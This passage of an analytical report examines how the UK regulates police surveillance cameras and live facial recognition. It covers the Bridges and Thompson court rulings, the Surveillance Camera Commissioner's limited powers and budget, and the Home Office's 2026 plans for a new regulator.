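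A code without penalties can acquire legal weight when a judge reads it alongside the other rules and decides whether, together, they limit the police tightly enough. If they do, the code helps the police defend what they did. If they don't, the interference is unlawful, even if officers followed every principle in the code.

In September 2019 the High Court ruled for the police. It found that the Data Protection Act 2018, the Surveillance Camera Code and the force's own policies together provided a sufficient legal framework. It also held that the police needed no new statutory power to use the technology, because the common law already let them gather information to prevent and detect crime.

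Porter, who was still Commissioner, had intervened in the case. In written submissions he described the code as a "full system approach" to regulating surveillance cameras, and the judges agreed. The Information Commissioner also intervened, but supported Bridges on this issue. Her lawyers argued that the law should specify who could go on a watchlist, and that somebody independent should authorise each use.

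Porter, an overseer without powers, was therefore vouching for existing rules that the regulator with powers called too loose. He had doubts himself, and had earlier called the legislation less than wholly satisfactory in a statement that Bridges's lawyers could quote. But an official whose job is to promote a code is badly placed to argue in court that it is inadequate. His own guidance also carried less weight than the minister's code. The judges noted that his March 2019 advice to police on facial recognition created no legally enforceable standard.

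### What the Court of Appeal found missing

Bridges appealed and won on three of his five grounds. In *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the rules left too much discretion to individual officers over who could go on a watchlist and where the police could use the cameras.

On the first question, one of the force's documents allowed watchlists to include people "where intelligence is required". The High Court had seen nothing wrong with listing people of possible interest for intelligence purposes, but the Court of Appeal thought this could cover anyone the police were interested in. On the second question, the force could point only to a statement that it had used the system at all types of event, from concerts to indoor arenas, which did not limit its future use.

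The judges accepted that the more intrusive a technology is, the more precise the rules for it must be. They considered live facial recognition more intrusive than taking ordinary photographs but less intrusive than keeping people's DNA. It was new, and it automatically processed sensitive data about large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police.

The 2013 Surveillance Camera Code said that operators should have "a clear policy" on whose details went into a database used for matching. The Court of Appeal read South Wales Police's documents as containing no such policy, and the Commissioner had no power to make the force write one. But the code was also at fault, because it did not say what such a policy should contain or where police could use the cameras. Porter's guidance had the same two gaps, which he could have filled without any new powers. The judges suggested that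 the Home Secretary might amend the code to make forces' policies more consistent, though they declined to decide whether the rules had to be national.

In a Surveillance Camera Commissioner statement after the ruling, Porter said he was glad the judges had recognised the code and his guidance as key parts of the legal framework. The judges had recognised both, but they had also found the framework insufficient.

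The other two successful grounds concerned the force's preparation. The force had assumed in its data protection impact assessment that the cameras would not infringe Article 8, so it failed to assess the risks of giving officers so much discretion.

The last ground was the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The force relied on a police constable's review of 290 alerts, 208 of them false. He found that 98 per cent of the true matches and 98.5 per cent of the false ones involved white people, and concluded that the software was unbiased. But he did not know the ethnicity of the people who had walked past the cameras without triggering an alert, so he could not work out an error rate for any group. If very few Black people had walked past, even a handful of false matches among them would have meant a high error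 rate.

For commercial reasons, the manufacturer would not disclose its training data. The Court of Appeal thought this understandable, but held that it did not excuse the force, which had "never sought to satisfy themselves" that the software was free of unacceptable bias. Having an officer check each match was not enough either, because people also misidentify faces.

The equality duty resembles the duty to have regard to the Surveillance Camera Code, since both require an authority to consider something properly rather than reach a particular result. The judges enforced the equality duty strictly, saying that it was "not a question of ticking boxes" and that an authority without the relevant information might have to get it. This suggests that a duty to have regard can be demanding when somebody can take a public body to court over it. However, Bridges did not separately claim that the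 force had disregarded the code, so the case does not settle whether judges would be as strict about that.

### How the revised code responded

The Home Office's revised code took effect in January 2022, 17 months after the ruling. It addressed each of the main criticisms, at least briefly.

| Issue in the Bridges case | Code of 2013 | Revised code |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes on a watchlist | Operators should have "a clear policy" | Chief constables should publish the categories of people |
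| Where police use live recognition | No specific criteria | Chief constables should publish their criteria for deployment |
| Faces that match nobody | General limits on keeping data | Police should delete the biometric data immediately or almost immediately |
| Bias | Systems should be "suitably validated" | Validation should include a check for unacceptable bias |

Under the revision, chief constables should publish their criteria, but they decide what those criteria are. One force could limit its watchlists to people wanted for violent crimes while another included everyone wanted for shoplifting, and both could follow the code. The Court of Appeal had not required more, because it accepted that local policies could supply the missing rules.

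Campaigners wanted Parliament to set the limits instead. In June 2026, according to SC Media, Big Brother Watch was still urging the Metropolitan Police to stop using live facial recognition until Parliament legislated. By then its director had helped bring the second major court case, which depended on how much a police force could decide by writing its own policy.

### The challenge to the Met's policy

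Police wrongly stopped Shaun Thompson, a charity volunteer, near London Bridge in February 2024 after the software matched him with a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the Met's policy left officers too free to decide where, why and against whom to use the cameras. They relied on the right to private life, and on the rights to free expression and assembly because cameras near a protest might deter people from attending.

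The High Court's *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026) dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. Under the Met's policy of September 2024, officers could use live facial recognition in only three situations:

- at hotspots for crime or missing persons;
- to protect major events and critical infrastructure;
- where specific intelligence suggested that a wanted person was likely to be at a location.

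The policy also set criteria for watchlists and required senior authorisation. Before each deployment, officers had to assess whether it was proportionate, including whether it might deter lawful protest. The claimants objected that the police could use "operational experience" to designate a crime hotspot, which sounded like an officer's hunch. The judges read the phrase to mean the whole force's experience, used alongside crime data and intelligence reports.

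In both cases, the courts applied the same test to the police force's rules. South Wales Police lost because its rules did not properly limit who could be on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras, and the Met won because its rules did. The official summary of the Thompson ruling relies on the Met's policy and does not mention the Surveillance Camera Code. The revised code may have encouraged the Met to publish its criteria, but the Bridges ruling would have done so too, so it is hard to tell how much the code added.

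This test depends more on how clear the rules are than on how tightly they limit the police. The High Court said that a broad police power can be lawful if clear rules and safeguards constrain it. The judges also rejected the argument that live facial recognition had become materially more intrusive since the Bridges case, so they saw no need for stricter rules. Yet the Met's Croydon pilot alone, which ended shortly before the judgment, had covered nearly as many passers-by as the number of faces South Wales Police may have scanned in its first 50 or so deployments.

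The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the Met had breached its equality duty, so the judges did not rule on either. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, observes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Lawyers writing in the New Law Journal thought the ruling could have significant implications for other uses of AI by public authorities. On the day of the judgment, Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that the decision was "set to be appealed".

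### Lawsuits as a substitute for enforcement

The police accepted that Bridges, Thompson and Carlo were all entitled to sue under human rights law, so getting into court was not the main obstacle in either case. But people can only sue if they know that the police may have scanned them, and the Court of Appeal thought it reasonable to suppose that many did not know. Liberty also supported Bridges, and Carlo runs a campaign group. A shopper with a similar complaint but no such backing would be much less likely to pursue it for years.

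People are even less likely to find out about retrospective searches, which investigators run out of public view. Neither case covered these searches, although laboratory tests found the most serious bias in them. A regulator with a right to inspect records could examine those searches without waiting for a victim to come forward.

Litigation was also slow. Nearly 32 months passed between the use of cameras in Queen Street and the Court of Appeal's ruling, and nearly 26 between Thompson's stop and the High Court's ruling. Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, a barristers' blog post, noted that more than five years separated the two cases. Police kept using the technology while both were under way. The Met began and finished its Croydon pilot before the court ruled on its policy, and announced the expansion to the West End and Soho two months after winning the case. Mark Rowley, the head of the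 Met, said that policing would fail if it were not "allowed to keep pace with criminals through technology", according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

The rules can also change before a court reviews them. The High Court upheld a policy that the Met had adopted nearly seven months after officers stopped Thompson. The claim did not cover earlier versions, so the judges never decided whether the policy in force on the day of his stop was lawful.

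Judges also consider a narrower range of evidence than a regulator could. In Thompson's case they stressed that they were not deciding whether facial recognition was a good policing tool. They refused to admit a professor's reports on how widely the cameras reached and how well they worked. They also excluded or gave no weight to much of Carlo's evidence because she had acted as an advocate rather than a witness of fact.

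Bridges also argued that scanning whole crowds was disproportionate. The Court of Appeal said that the effect on him was negligible, and that a negligible effect did not carry more weight because other people had experienced it too. It left open a broader approach for challenges to a general policy, but his complaint concerned two particular days. A regulator could look beyond one person's experience and ask whether the arrests that followed justified scanning half a million faces.

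Even when Bridges won, the judges did not order the force to do anything. The parties had agreed that a declaration would be enough, so the judges declared that the force had acted unlawfully on the two dates and in its continuing use of the system. They did not fine the force or tell it what its new policies should contain. It could use the cameras lawfully again once it had proper rules and assessments in place.

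The ruling influenced other forces mainly through precedent. The High Court has to follow the Court of Appeal, so any chief constable without clear rules on watchlists and locations could expect to lose a similar case. On bias, the judges said only that they "would hope" other forces would want to test their software. The ruling may have helped prompt the Met's laboratory test, which the Met obtained funding for the following year. Forces still lobbied later to keep a biased version of the retrospective system.

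One problem in the Bridges case was resolved without a ruling. The law required South Wales Police to have a policy document on its handling of sensitive data, and in 2019 the High Court doubted that the force's version was detailed enough. The Information Commissioner published guidance that November, and the force had rewritten the document by the time the Court of Appeal gave judgment nine months later. The Information Commissioner could have taken enforcement action if the force had ignored the guidance.

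## What the Commissioner's reports asked for and how long change took

Bridges won his case about 22 months after bringing it. The Commissioner can ask for change without going to court, through an annual report that the Home Secretary must lay before Parliament. The table tracks six of the main requests that Tony Porter and his successors made.

| Request | First made | Who had to act | What happened |
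|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint a senior officer to answer for cameras | After the 2017 police survey; 2018/19 for councils | Chief constables and council chief executives | Accepted within about two years |
| Update the Surveillance Camera Code | By 2018 | Home Office | Partly accepted in January 2022 |
| Stop using cameras from companies subject to China's intelligence law | After March 2021 | Cabinet Office, police and councils | Partly accepted in November 2022 |
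| Extend the code to hospitals, schools and transport | February 2016 | Home Secretary, with Parliament's approval | Not accepted; ministers promised a wider law in November 2026 |
| Pass a statute on number plate recognition | Before the 2018/19 report | Home Office and Parliament | Ignored; the Commissioner was still seeking reform in October 2023 |
| Provide more staff and money | 2017/18 or earlier | Home Office | Ignored; later Commissioners repeated it |

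By this count, one request succeeded, two partly succeeded and three failed, although the government may still bring some hospitals and schools under a code. Choosing different requests would change these totals, but police and councils would probably still differ from ministers in what they accepted.

### Senior officers

By mid-2019, police forces had appointed senior officers to answer for their cameras. During 2018/19, Porter, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked the chief executives of all councils in England and Wales to do the same. He wrote in his report for that year that about 95 per cent of councils had such an officer.

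Chief constables and chief executives could do this on their own authority and at little cost. Police forces also had a model to copy, since they had long had a senior officer responsible for covert surveillance. The 95 per cent figure is probably the office's best result with councils.

It is less clear whether the appointments improved supervision. Few councils answered the 2022 survey, which may mean that some of the officers had moved on, or had the title but little time for the work.

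Porter had a similar experience when he tried to get councils and police to work more closely together. Councils run most publicly owned CCTV, and the police are the main users of its footage. But the police often failed to tell councils whether the footage had helped, so CCTV managers struggled to defend their budgets and some councils were switching cameras off. Porter asked the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates police forces, to consider supporting a model agreement. An assistant chief constable took up the work, and by the time of the 2018/19 report the two sides had nearly agreed a text. But in 2022 only 40 per cent of the councils that replied said they collaborated with the police, according to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's report for 2022/23.

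### How far the code fell behind

Ministers took much longer to update the code than police took to start using live facial recognition.

| Date | Event | Time from the Met's first trial |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | The first code takes effect | About 3 years before |
| 2016 | The Met begins its trials of live facial recognition | – |
| 2018 | The Home Office promises to refresh the code | About 2 years after |
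| August 2020 | The Court of Appeal rules for Bridges | About 4 years after |
| January 2022 | The revised code takes effect | More than 5 years after |
| November 2026 | The Home Office sets out plans for a new law | About 10 years after |

The first code lasted almost eight and a half years. For more than five of those years, police were using live facial recognition under a code that predated the Met's trials.

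The Home Office promised in its 2018 biometrics strategy to update the code, and took more than three years to do it. Porter called progress "glacial". He did not think the job was difficult, because he believed the code needed updating and additions but few cuts. One possible reason for the delay is that different parts of the Home Office dealt with overt and covert surveillance, an arrangement Porter described as fractured.

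The Bridges ruling probably did more than Porter's reports to prompt the revision, since the changes closely followed the judges' criticisms. Porter's successor, Fraser Sampson, later complained that ministers had been reluctant to make major changes.

Porter was much faster when he could act alone. He issued new guidance on live facial recognition, *Facing the Camera*, less than five months after the ruling, before he left office at the end of 2020. Ministers took 17 months to revise the code. This supports the argument that advisory bodies can keep pace with technology, but only for guidance they write themselves, which carries less legal weight. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner (2024) noted that the revised code was still the only statutory guidance on facial recognition.

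New legislation is taking even longer. In a statement on 17 November 2026, William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, said he was waiting for the government to put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

### Hospitals, schools and number plates

In a review he sent to ministers in February 2016, Porter recommended adding more organisations to the list of relevant authorities, and he repeated the recommendation in later reports. He called it "absolute nonsense" that the smallest parish council had to have regard to the code while the operators of huge camera systems did not. A hospital might have hundreds of cameras in its buildings, more worn by its security guards, and number plate readers in its car park. Porter had heard that some hospitals were also considering facial recognition.

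The government told Porter that the Data Protection Act 2018 gave enough reassurance. He disagreed because the Act governs what an organisation does with personal data, and he was also concerned with the decision to watch people in the first place.

Ten years and nine months after the review, Webster welcomed a plan to extend the new framework "across public services", with a similar code for businesses. The extension may be modest. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reported that the bill would cover law enforcement and "limited safeguarding uses", which might exclude most of a hospital's ordinary CCTV.

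Porter also wanted a single statute for number plate recognition. In his 2017/18 report he wrote that about 9,000 cameras were feeding police systems 25 to 40 million readings a day, at least 11 million more than in 2011, and that nearly 20 billion records were in storage. The police had their own detailed standards, but their legal authority came from general laws, such as those on data protection and human rights. Porter's advisory group on the subject warned of legal risks because the police had too little evidence of how useful the data was.

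The police responded to some of this. They began work on a way to measure the value of number plate readers in arrests and savings, and reviewed camera locations to remove any cameras they didn't strictly need. The government did not introduce the statute. Meanwhile, local authorities were using the same technology to enforce clean air zones, which the police standards did not cover. In October 2023, shortly before he left, Sampson wrote to the Transport Secretary to ask for more modern regulation of the whole system.

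### Chinese cameras

Sampson's best-known campaign was against surveillance equipment from Chinese companies. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, so critics feared that cameras on British buildings could be used for spying. Sampson also objected to buying from companies whose products had been linked to ethnic profiling and human rights abuses.

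His own office had previously worked with one of these companies. In 2019 Porter launched Secure by Default, a scheme that let manufacturers certify that their cameras met minimum cyber security standards. Several manufacturers helped develop the standards, including Hikvision, a Chinese company.

On 24 November 2022, less than two years after Sampson took office, a Cabinet Office minister told government departments to stop installing equipment from companies subject to the Chinese law on sensitive sites. Sampson welcomed this, but only as a first step. The instruction did not bind police forces or councils, and he thought it left open what counted as a sensitive site. It also dealt with new installations, while he wanted the existing cameras, which he called "digital asbestos", removed.

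He also made some progress with the police. The chair of the National Police Chiefs' Council's ethics committee accepted his case against buying from the companies concerned, even where procurement rules allowed it. Some public bodies removed the equipment or promised not to buy more.

It is hard to know how much of this to credit to Sampson. He acknowledged help from ministers, chief officers, councils, campaigners, academics and the news media, and said that new laws on foreign investment and procurement had added weight to his work. In the statement, the minister attributed the decision instead to a review by the government's own security officials, who had concluded that the threat to the UK and the cameras' growing capability and connectivity called for more controls. Ministers therefore acted on the security argument, and the ethical argument had more influence on the police than on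 them.

Sampson also wanted a national review of how many publicly owned cameras there were and where. He was still seeking this count more than a decade after Parliament debated rival estimates of the number of cameras in Britain. In his last days in office he discussed the review with another Cabinet Office minister, and they agreed that a further meeting would be useful.

### Late and unpublished reports

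Publicity works best when it is prompt, but the Commissioner does not control when reports are published. Porter's report for the year to March 2019 came out in June 2020. Sampson's last report came out less than three months after he signed it, and the next one took less than two. But Whitelaw signed her letter to the Home Secretary on 31 October 2025, at the end of her term, and her report did not come out until 19 May 2026 (Whitelaw 2026, *Biometrics Commissioner's valedictory report*).

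Ministers can delay a special report for longer. In November 2022 Sampson wrote to the Home Secretary about a problem with how police kept DNA and fingerprints for national security reasons, which he thought could affect public trust. The Home Secretary replied in March 2023. Sampson believed the law required the Home Office to publish the exchange and that no national security reason prevented it. By the end of October, nearly a year after he first wrote, the department was still considering whether to publish it.

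### Three staff and £300,000

In 2018/19 Porter worked part-time, with three staff and a budget of £300,000. That was less than £700 for each of the 400 or more councils and 46 police forces whose compliance he was supposed to encourage. At times between a quarter and half of the staff posts were vacant. The office's national strategy on surveillance cameras had 11 strands, each led by an unpaid expert.

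The office also had no lawyer, although Porter increasingly had to comment on difficult legal questions. He asked for a separate legal fund of at least £50,000, based on what the office had spent on the Bridges case. That sum was a sixth of its annual budget. He also proposed a team of seven full-time staff and a part-time lawyer, which he admitted was ambitious.

The office had so few people that it could count its activities more easily than measure their effects. In June 2019 it held the first Surveillance Camera Day, with two people doing much of the work. About 250 people visited control rooms at 12 organisations. Organisations downloaded a template for publishing basic facts about their cameras 379 times, but Porter had no feedback on whether any of them used it.

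Sampson took on both the camera and the biometrics posts in 2021 and wrote that he never had a full staff. His 2022/23 report listed only four visits to police forces, all to check how they handled DNA and fingerprints. Three were online, and one of those took place after the reporting year ended. Even at four visits a year, it would take more than ten years to reach all 43 territorial forces.

The latest annual report to cover cameras, for 2023/24, describes an office preparing to close because the government planned to abolish it. The office made no police visits and began no significant new work on cameras. Tony Eastaugh, commissioner from December 2023 to August 2024, wrote that it had been very difficult to interest Whitehall in the office's work. In *Commissioner welcomes Annual Report for England and Wales and calls for end*, Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, blamed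 the planned abolition for "limited independent oversight activity".

The abolition bill failed, but the post then stayed empty, as the government acknowledged in *New Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner announced*. Francesca Whitelaw became interim Biometrics Commissioner in July 2025 but did not take on the camera role. England and Wales had no Surveillance Camera Commissioner from August 2024 until Webster started in November 2025, while police use of live facial recognition was growing.

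### Weak powers or a weak budget?

The biometrics half of the Commissioner's job helps to separate the two explanations because it carries some binding power. When police decide to keep someone's DNA and fingerprints for national security reasons, the Commissioner reviews the decision and can order them to destroy the material. Whitelaw reviewed 136 of these decisions in about four months. She approved 115, challenged 17 and ordered deletion in four.

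However, about 550 cases were waiting when Whitelaw arrived, and she left a backlog of 677. The police can lawfully keep the material until the Commissioner reviews it, so her power did not help people whose cases she had not yet reviewed. An enforcement body without enough staff could have the same problem with facial recognition.

Even with this power, general recommendations were slow to take effect. Sampson and his predecessors complained that the software for these cases produced inaccurate records. For example, when police took DNA under a recent law on hostile state activity, the system could only record it under the wrong law. Whitelaw found in 2025 that an upgrade had dealt with some of the earlier requests, but problems remained.

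A bigger budget would have paid for more visits, and perhaps for better evidence on number plate readers. It would probably not have changed the government's mind about hospitals, since ministers thought data protection law was enough. Power over police forces would not have changed it either, because a regulator that can fine a chief constable still cannot make the Home Secretary introduce a bill.

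Most of the failed requests went to the Home Office, which appointed the Commissioner, decided how many staff the office had and wrote the code. If it turned down a request for more money and the Commissioner complained in a report, the Act did not oblige it to answer. Sampson found that government departments often ignored his letters to ministers. A legal duty to reply within a few months would have left ministers free to refuse, but they would have had to give reasons that Parliament could challenge.

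The Commissioner's lack of power better explains how police and councils responded. They readily appointed senior officers, but far fewer paid for an outside audit of their cameras, which took more effort and could expose failings. The deterrence model predicts this pattern.

The requests that succeeded were either easy to meet or backed by someone more powerful than the Commissioner. Police and councils could appoint a senior officer without waiting for a minister. The Home Office revised the code after the Court of Appeal found the existing rules inadequate, and the Cabinet Office restricted Chinese cameras when its own security officials recommended more controls. The Commissioner's advice may well have influenced these decisions, but ministers seldom acted on it alone.

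Porter, Sampson, Eastaugh and Whitelaw all raised the question of resources before leaving. In November 2026 the Home Office promised an independent watchdog for police use of current and future technologies. Webster welcomed the plan to give it compliance powers and asked whether it would have enough money and expertise to use them.

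## Merger, attempted abolition and the planned replacement

The plan for a stronger watchdog reverses an earlier policy. In 2023 a previous government asked Parliament to abolish both the Commissioner and the Surveillance Camera Code, arguing that other bodies already did the work.

### One person in two posts

The government gave Fraser Sampson both the camera and the biometrics posts in 2021 without changing the Act that had created them separately. He could therefore make binding decisions about some DNA and fingerprints but could still only advise on cameras.

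Combining the posts made some sense, since facial recognition involves both cameras and biometric data. It also let Sampson write one annual report instead of two. But he gained no new power over cameras, and the government could still fill one post and leave the other empty, as it did in July 2025.

### The bill to abolish the Commissioner

In September 2021 the government consulted on a wide reform of data law that included ending the Commissioner's role. More than 500 people and organisations responded. *Changes to the functions of the BSCC* (Fussey and Webster, 2023) reported that the government had not published their submissions two years later. Pete Fussey had earlier observed the Met's facial recognition trials, and William Webster, a professor at the University of Stirling, later became Commissioner.

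Ministers withdrew their first bill and introduced a second, the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill, on 8 March 2023. It would have abolished both commissioners' posts, the annual report to Parliament and the Home Secretary's duty to publish a code. It would have moved decisions about keeping DNA and fingerprints to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees covert surveillance, but it did not transfer the work on surveillance cameras to anyone.

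In the bill's explanatory notes, the government argued that the Information Commissioner already oversaw all use of personal data, including camera footage, and published guidance on it. It said police, councils and the public would find the rules easier to follow "without duplication by the Surveillance Camera Code and Commissioner".

The argument for abolition had some force, because ministers would be removing an adviser and keeping the body with binding power. A shop with 50 cameras has no duty to consider the Surveillance Camera Code, but it must obey data protection law. The Information Commissioner also covers the whole of the UK and can impose penalties. Fussey and Webster acknowledged that only the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) could properly be called a regulator.

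### What Fussey and Webster expected to disappear

Fussey and Webster replied that surveillance can do harm that has little to do with data. A camera pointed at a mosque may discourage people from going there, even if the operator stores the footage securely and deletes it on time. Software that works less well for one ethnic group harms people as a group, while data protection law mainly protects individuals. Data protection law may cover more of these harms than they suggest, because it also requires the police to show that they need the data. But the Surveillance Camera Code covers the whole system, including the decision to put up a camera.

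They also pointed out that the ICO did not seem to think it was already doing the Commissioner's job. It had told the government that it could take on more work "subject to appropriate funding", but it would have needed little extra money if the two offices had been duplicating each other. The ICO's strategic plan mentioned CCTV once. Parliament had also created the Commissioner's post 28 years after the ICO's, which it would have had little reason to do if the ICO had been enough.

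The ICO's penalties were a weaker threat than they looked because its stated position was not to fine public bodies. Fussey and Webster found that it had rarely investigated cameras in public places. The ICO has since audited several police forces' use of facial recognition, so that criticism is dated, but the audits dealt with data protection and did not replace the code.

Much of the work that the bill would have ended was not set out in the Act. The Commissioner's office had built up a national strategy, the self-assessment tool, the certification scheme, technical standards, training and a guide for buyers of cameras. It also answered questions, and camera operators told Fussey and Webster that early advice had saved them from expensive mistakes. Without such advice, operators might break the law unknowingly, or read it so cautiously that they gave up legitimate uses of cameras. An ICO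 investigation after the event would be a poor substitute.

Fussey and Webster concluded that these activities were popular and had raised standards. This is the least reliable part of their analysis. The Commissioner's office commissioned the work, both men had led parts of its national strategy, and their interviewees were mostly specialists who dealt with the office. Fussey and Webster described their analysis as wholly independent, and it may well have been, but they did not measure standards before and after. The services were probably valuable to their users, but the 2022 surveys showed that many organisations did not use them.

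Their criticism of the bill's treatment of new technology is more convincing. Ministers said they wanted broad principles that would not date, but the bill did not state them. It made specific arrangements only for DNA and fingerprints, the oldest biometric technologies that police use. Three years earlier, the Court of Appeal had found that police needed clearer rules on facial recognition, and had treated the code as one place to put them. Fussey and Webster wanted to keep the code and strengthen the Commissioner. They thought the Investigatory Powers Commissioner might be able to take on some of the work if ministers insisted on abolition.

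### More than a year without a camera commissioner

Sampson gave MPs on the bill committee an early version of this analysis in May 2023, but the government went ahead with the bill. It was still before Parliament when the prime minister called a general election for July 2024, and it fell.

The Commissioner's post remained in law, but its camera role was vacant from August 2024 until Webster took up both the camera and biometrics roles on 1 November 2025. Biometric Update reported that the biometrics role had been empty for just under a year before its interim holder arrived.

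The vacancy was an accidental, partial test of abolition. The code stayed in force and police still had to have regard to it, but there was no Commissioner to encourage them to do so. Nobody surveyed forces or councils in that role either, so we can't tell whether their compliance slipped.

The effect on biometrics is clearer, since nobody else could decide the DNA and fingerprint cases that piled up. Webster (2026) later asked, in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, for a law that would let deputies act when the post is empty. The Information Commissioner and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner can already delegate in this way. Without such a law, ministers could disable even a new regulator with much stronger powers by being slow to appoint someone.

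### Why the government changed course

The Home Office's consultation ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. Its *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) maintained that police could already use facial recognition lawfully, but said the rules were too complicated. To understand why police were scanning faces on the local high street, someone in Croydon would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the force's own policies and assessments.

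The department's main concern was that the existing framework did not give police enough confidence to use facial recognition "at significantly greater scale", or consistently reassure the public. It did not argue that the Commissioner's advice had failed. The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) predicted that clearer law would lead police to use the technology more, resulting in more arrests and more work for the courts. The new body is therefore meant to make expansion acceptable as well as to restrain it, which helps explain why police leaders and civil liberties groups can both support a new law while wanting different things from it.

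Like its predecessor, the new government complained that there were too many overseers, but it proposed the opposite remedy. The Home Office promised a "one stop shop" that would combine the Commissioner's office with the Forensic Science Regulator, which sets standards for forensic evidence. But the options assessment lists seven bodies or types of body that oversee police use of these technologies, including the ICO and the police inspectorate, so merging two of them would leave six.

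Officials asked the public about twelve possible powers and duties for the new body, including investigating misuse, receiving complaints, issuing compliance notices and asking a court to stop a police force from using a technology. Fines were not on the list. The list also included a power to "request" information from forces. The Commissioner can already do that, so the power would be new only if forces had to answer.

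### What the new body might cost

The options assessment compares only two choices, keeping the present system and creating a new framework with a single regulator. Officials did not consider the obvious middle option of giving the existing Commissioner a few more powers, such as a right to inspect records, and leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

The headline estimate of the net cost, £0.5 million, covers only a small team to set up the new body and about £40,000 for three senior officers in each force to read 150 pages of guidance. It excludes the cost of running the body, changing police procedures and dealing with any extra arrests. Officials did not put a value on the benefits either.

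They did give a rough range for running costs elsewhere in the options assessment.

| Organisation | Annual running cost, 2025/26 prices |
|---|---|
| Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner | £0.65 million |
| Forensic Science Regulator | £1.55 million |
| New body, lower estimate | £2.2 million |
| New body, upper estimate | £7.0 million |

The lower estimate is the sum of the two existing budgets, so it includes no money for the additional powers. With that budget, the new body could in theory issue orders but might struggle to find out when one was needed. The upper estimate is based on a comparison with the office of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, which officials chose because the new body might have to approve some uses of facial recognition in advance. Creating the body would cost a further £1.1 million to £3.4 million.

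The Home Office said it would let the new system run for at least three years before considering whether to review it. It planned to judge success by data from police forces and the reactions of the public, the police and others. Neither would necessarily show whether the body had prevented wrongful stops. The police would again supply much of the evidence about their own compliance, so the new body would need to check it.

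### What the public told the government

The Home Office received 1,261 completed online responses and another 588 by email, according to EconoTimes. It rightly did not treat them as representative of public opinion. People with strong views are more likely to answer a consultation, so the responses are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of how many people hold a view.

The department relied on a nationally representative survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales to gauge public opinion. Two in three supported police use of facial recognition. Figures in the consultation document show that support varied a good deal with how the police used it.

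| Use | Always or usually acceptable | Sometimes acceptable | Never acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a suspect after the event | 81% | 16% | 1% |
| Live recognition to find vulnerable people | 66% | 26% | 5% |
| Live recognition to tackle crime | 59% | 29% | 8% |
| Checking someone's identity with an officer's phone | 50% | 34% | 11% |

The rest answered "don't know". People could choose from three degrees of acceptance but only one of rejection. Someone who thinks the police should hardly ever use live recognition would probably have picked "sometimes acceptable", so it would be misleading to add the first two columns and call the result support.

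Acceptance also depended on how serious the offence was. Eighty-nine per cent of people accepted live recognition for murder, but only 56 per cent did for antisocial behaviour. In another survey that the Home Office cites in its options assessment, about 70 per cent supported police use in criminal investigations, yet 46 per cent thought people should be able to opt out or give consent, neither of which police can offer to a crowd walking past a camera.

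These results are good evidence that most people accept some police use of the technology and want limits on it. They are weak evidence for any particular regulator, because the survey questions the Home Office published were about when police should use facial recognition, not whether an overseer should advise, inspect or give orders. The department also held discussions with under-represented groups, regulators, academics and campaigners, which could cover such questions in more depth.

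### The proposals of November 2026

The Home Office had promised to respond within 12 weeks of the consultation's end but took nearly 38. In the response, on 4 November 2026, ministers committed to a new law and a new independent body. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the body would take over and expand the work of existing overseers. The framework would also give police and other public bodies specific powers to use these technologies, along with obligations.

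The biggest change for police forces may be that they would have to comply with the code, whereas at present they need only have regard to it. The Home Office promised a new statutory code that all forces "must abide by". Police would have to use facial recognition in an intelligence-led and proportionate way, and only with technology that had passed independent tests for bias.

The table compares the Commissioner's present position with what the Home Office raised in its consultation and what it then announced.

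| Matter | The Commissioner now | Option raised in December 2025 | Announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking compliance | Can ask forces for information | Request information and investigate | Monitor compliance |
| Breach of the code | Can advise and criticise | Issue a compliance notice | Enforce standards |
| Serious breach | Can advise and criticise | Seek an injunction, with other bodies if necessary | Seek an injunction in "extreme cases" |
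| Writing the police code | Can advise the Home Secretary | New body publishes codes | Government writes the code in consultation with the new body |
| New technologies | Can advise | New body decides which ones to cover | New body makes recommendations to ministers |

To make a force switch off its cameras, the new body would need an injunction, which is a court order. It would have to collect evidence of a breach and persuade a judge, and the force could argue against it. The order would be binding, and a chief constable who disobeyed it could be in contempt of court. But going to court takes lawyers and money, as the Commissioner's office found even when it only intervened in the Bridges case.

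The Home Office named no sanction milder than an injunction in its announcement. If that were the body's only power, it would have the problem Ayres and Braithwaite described, where a regulator's only sanction is too drastic to use often. For example, if a police force kept poor records of why it put people on watchlists, a judge might well refuse to ban its cameras, and the body might not ask for a ban. A compliance notice giving the force two months to fix its records would suit the problem better. The promise to "enforce standards" leaves room for such notices, but including them in the bill would make a big difference to the body's daily work.

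The government also plans to write the police code itself after consulting the new body, although officials had earlier raised the possibility that the body would publish codes. The Home Office was slow to revise the last code, and it also funds facial recognition vans. The new body would enforce a code it didn't write, so it could do little if the code were out of date or too loose.

The wording of the proposed test for live recognition would affect how often police could use it, however strictly an enforcement body applied the test. According to the announcement, police would use live recognition only when they believed that wanted people "could be present in an area", which is nearly always true in central London. If the final code asked for specific intelligence that a person was likely to be there, police could deploy the cameras far less often.

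The Home Office promised a separate legal code for businesses, including shops that use facial recognition against thieves. This went further than its original proposal to confine the framework to law enforcement and consider whether others should have "due regard" to it.

### What the Commissioner wanted

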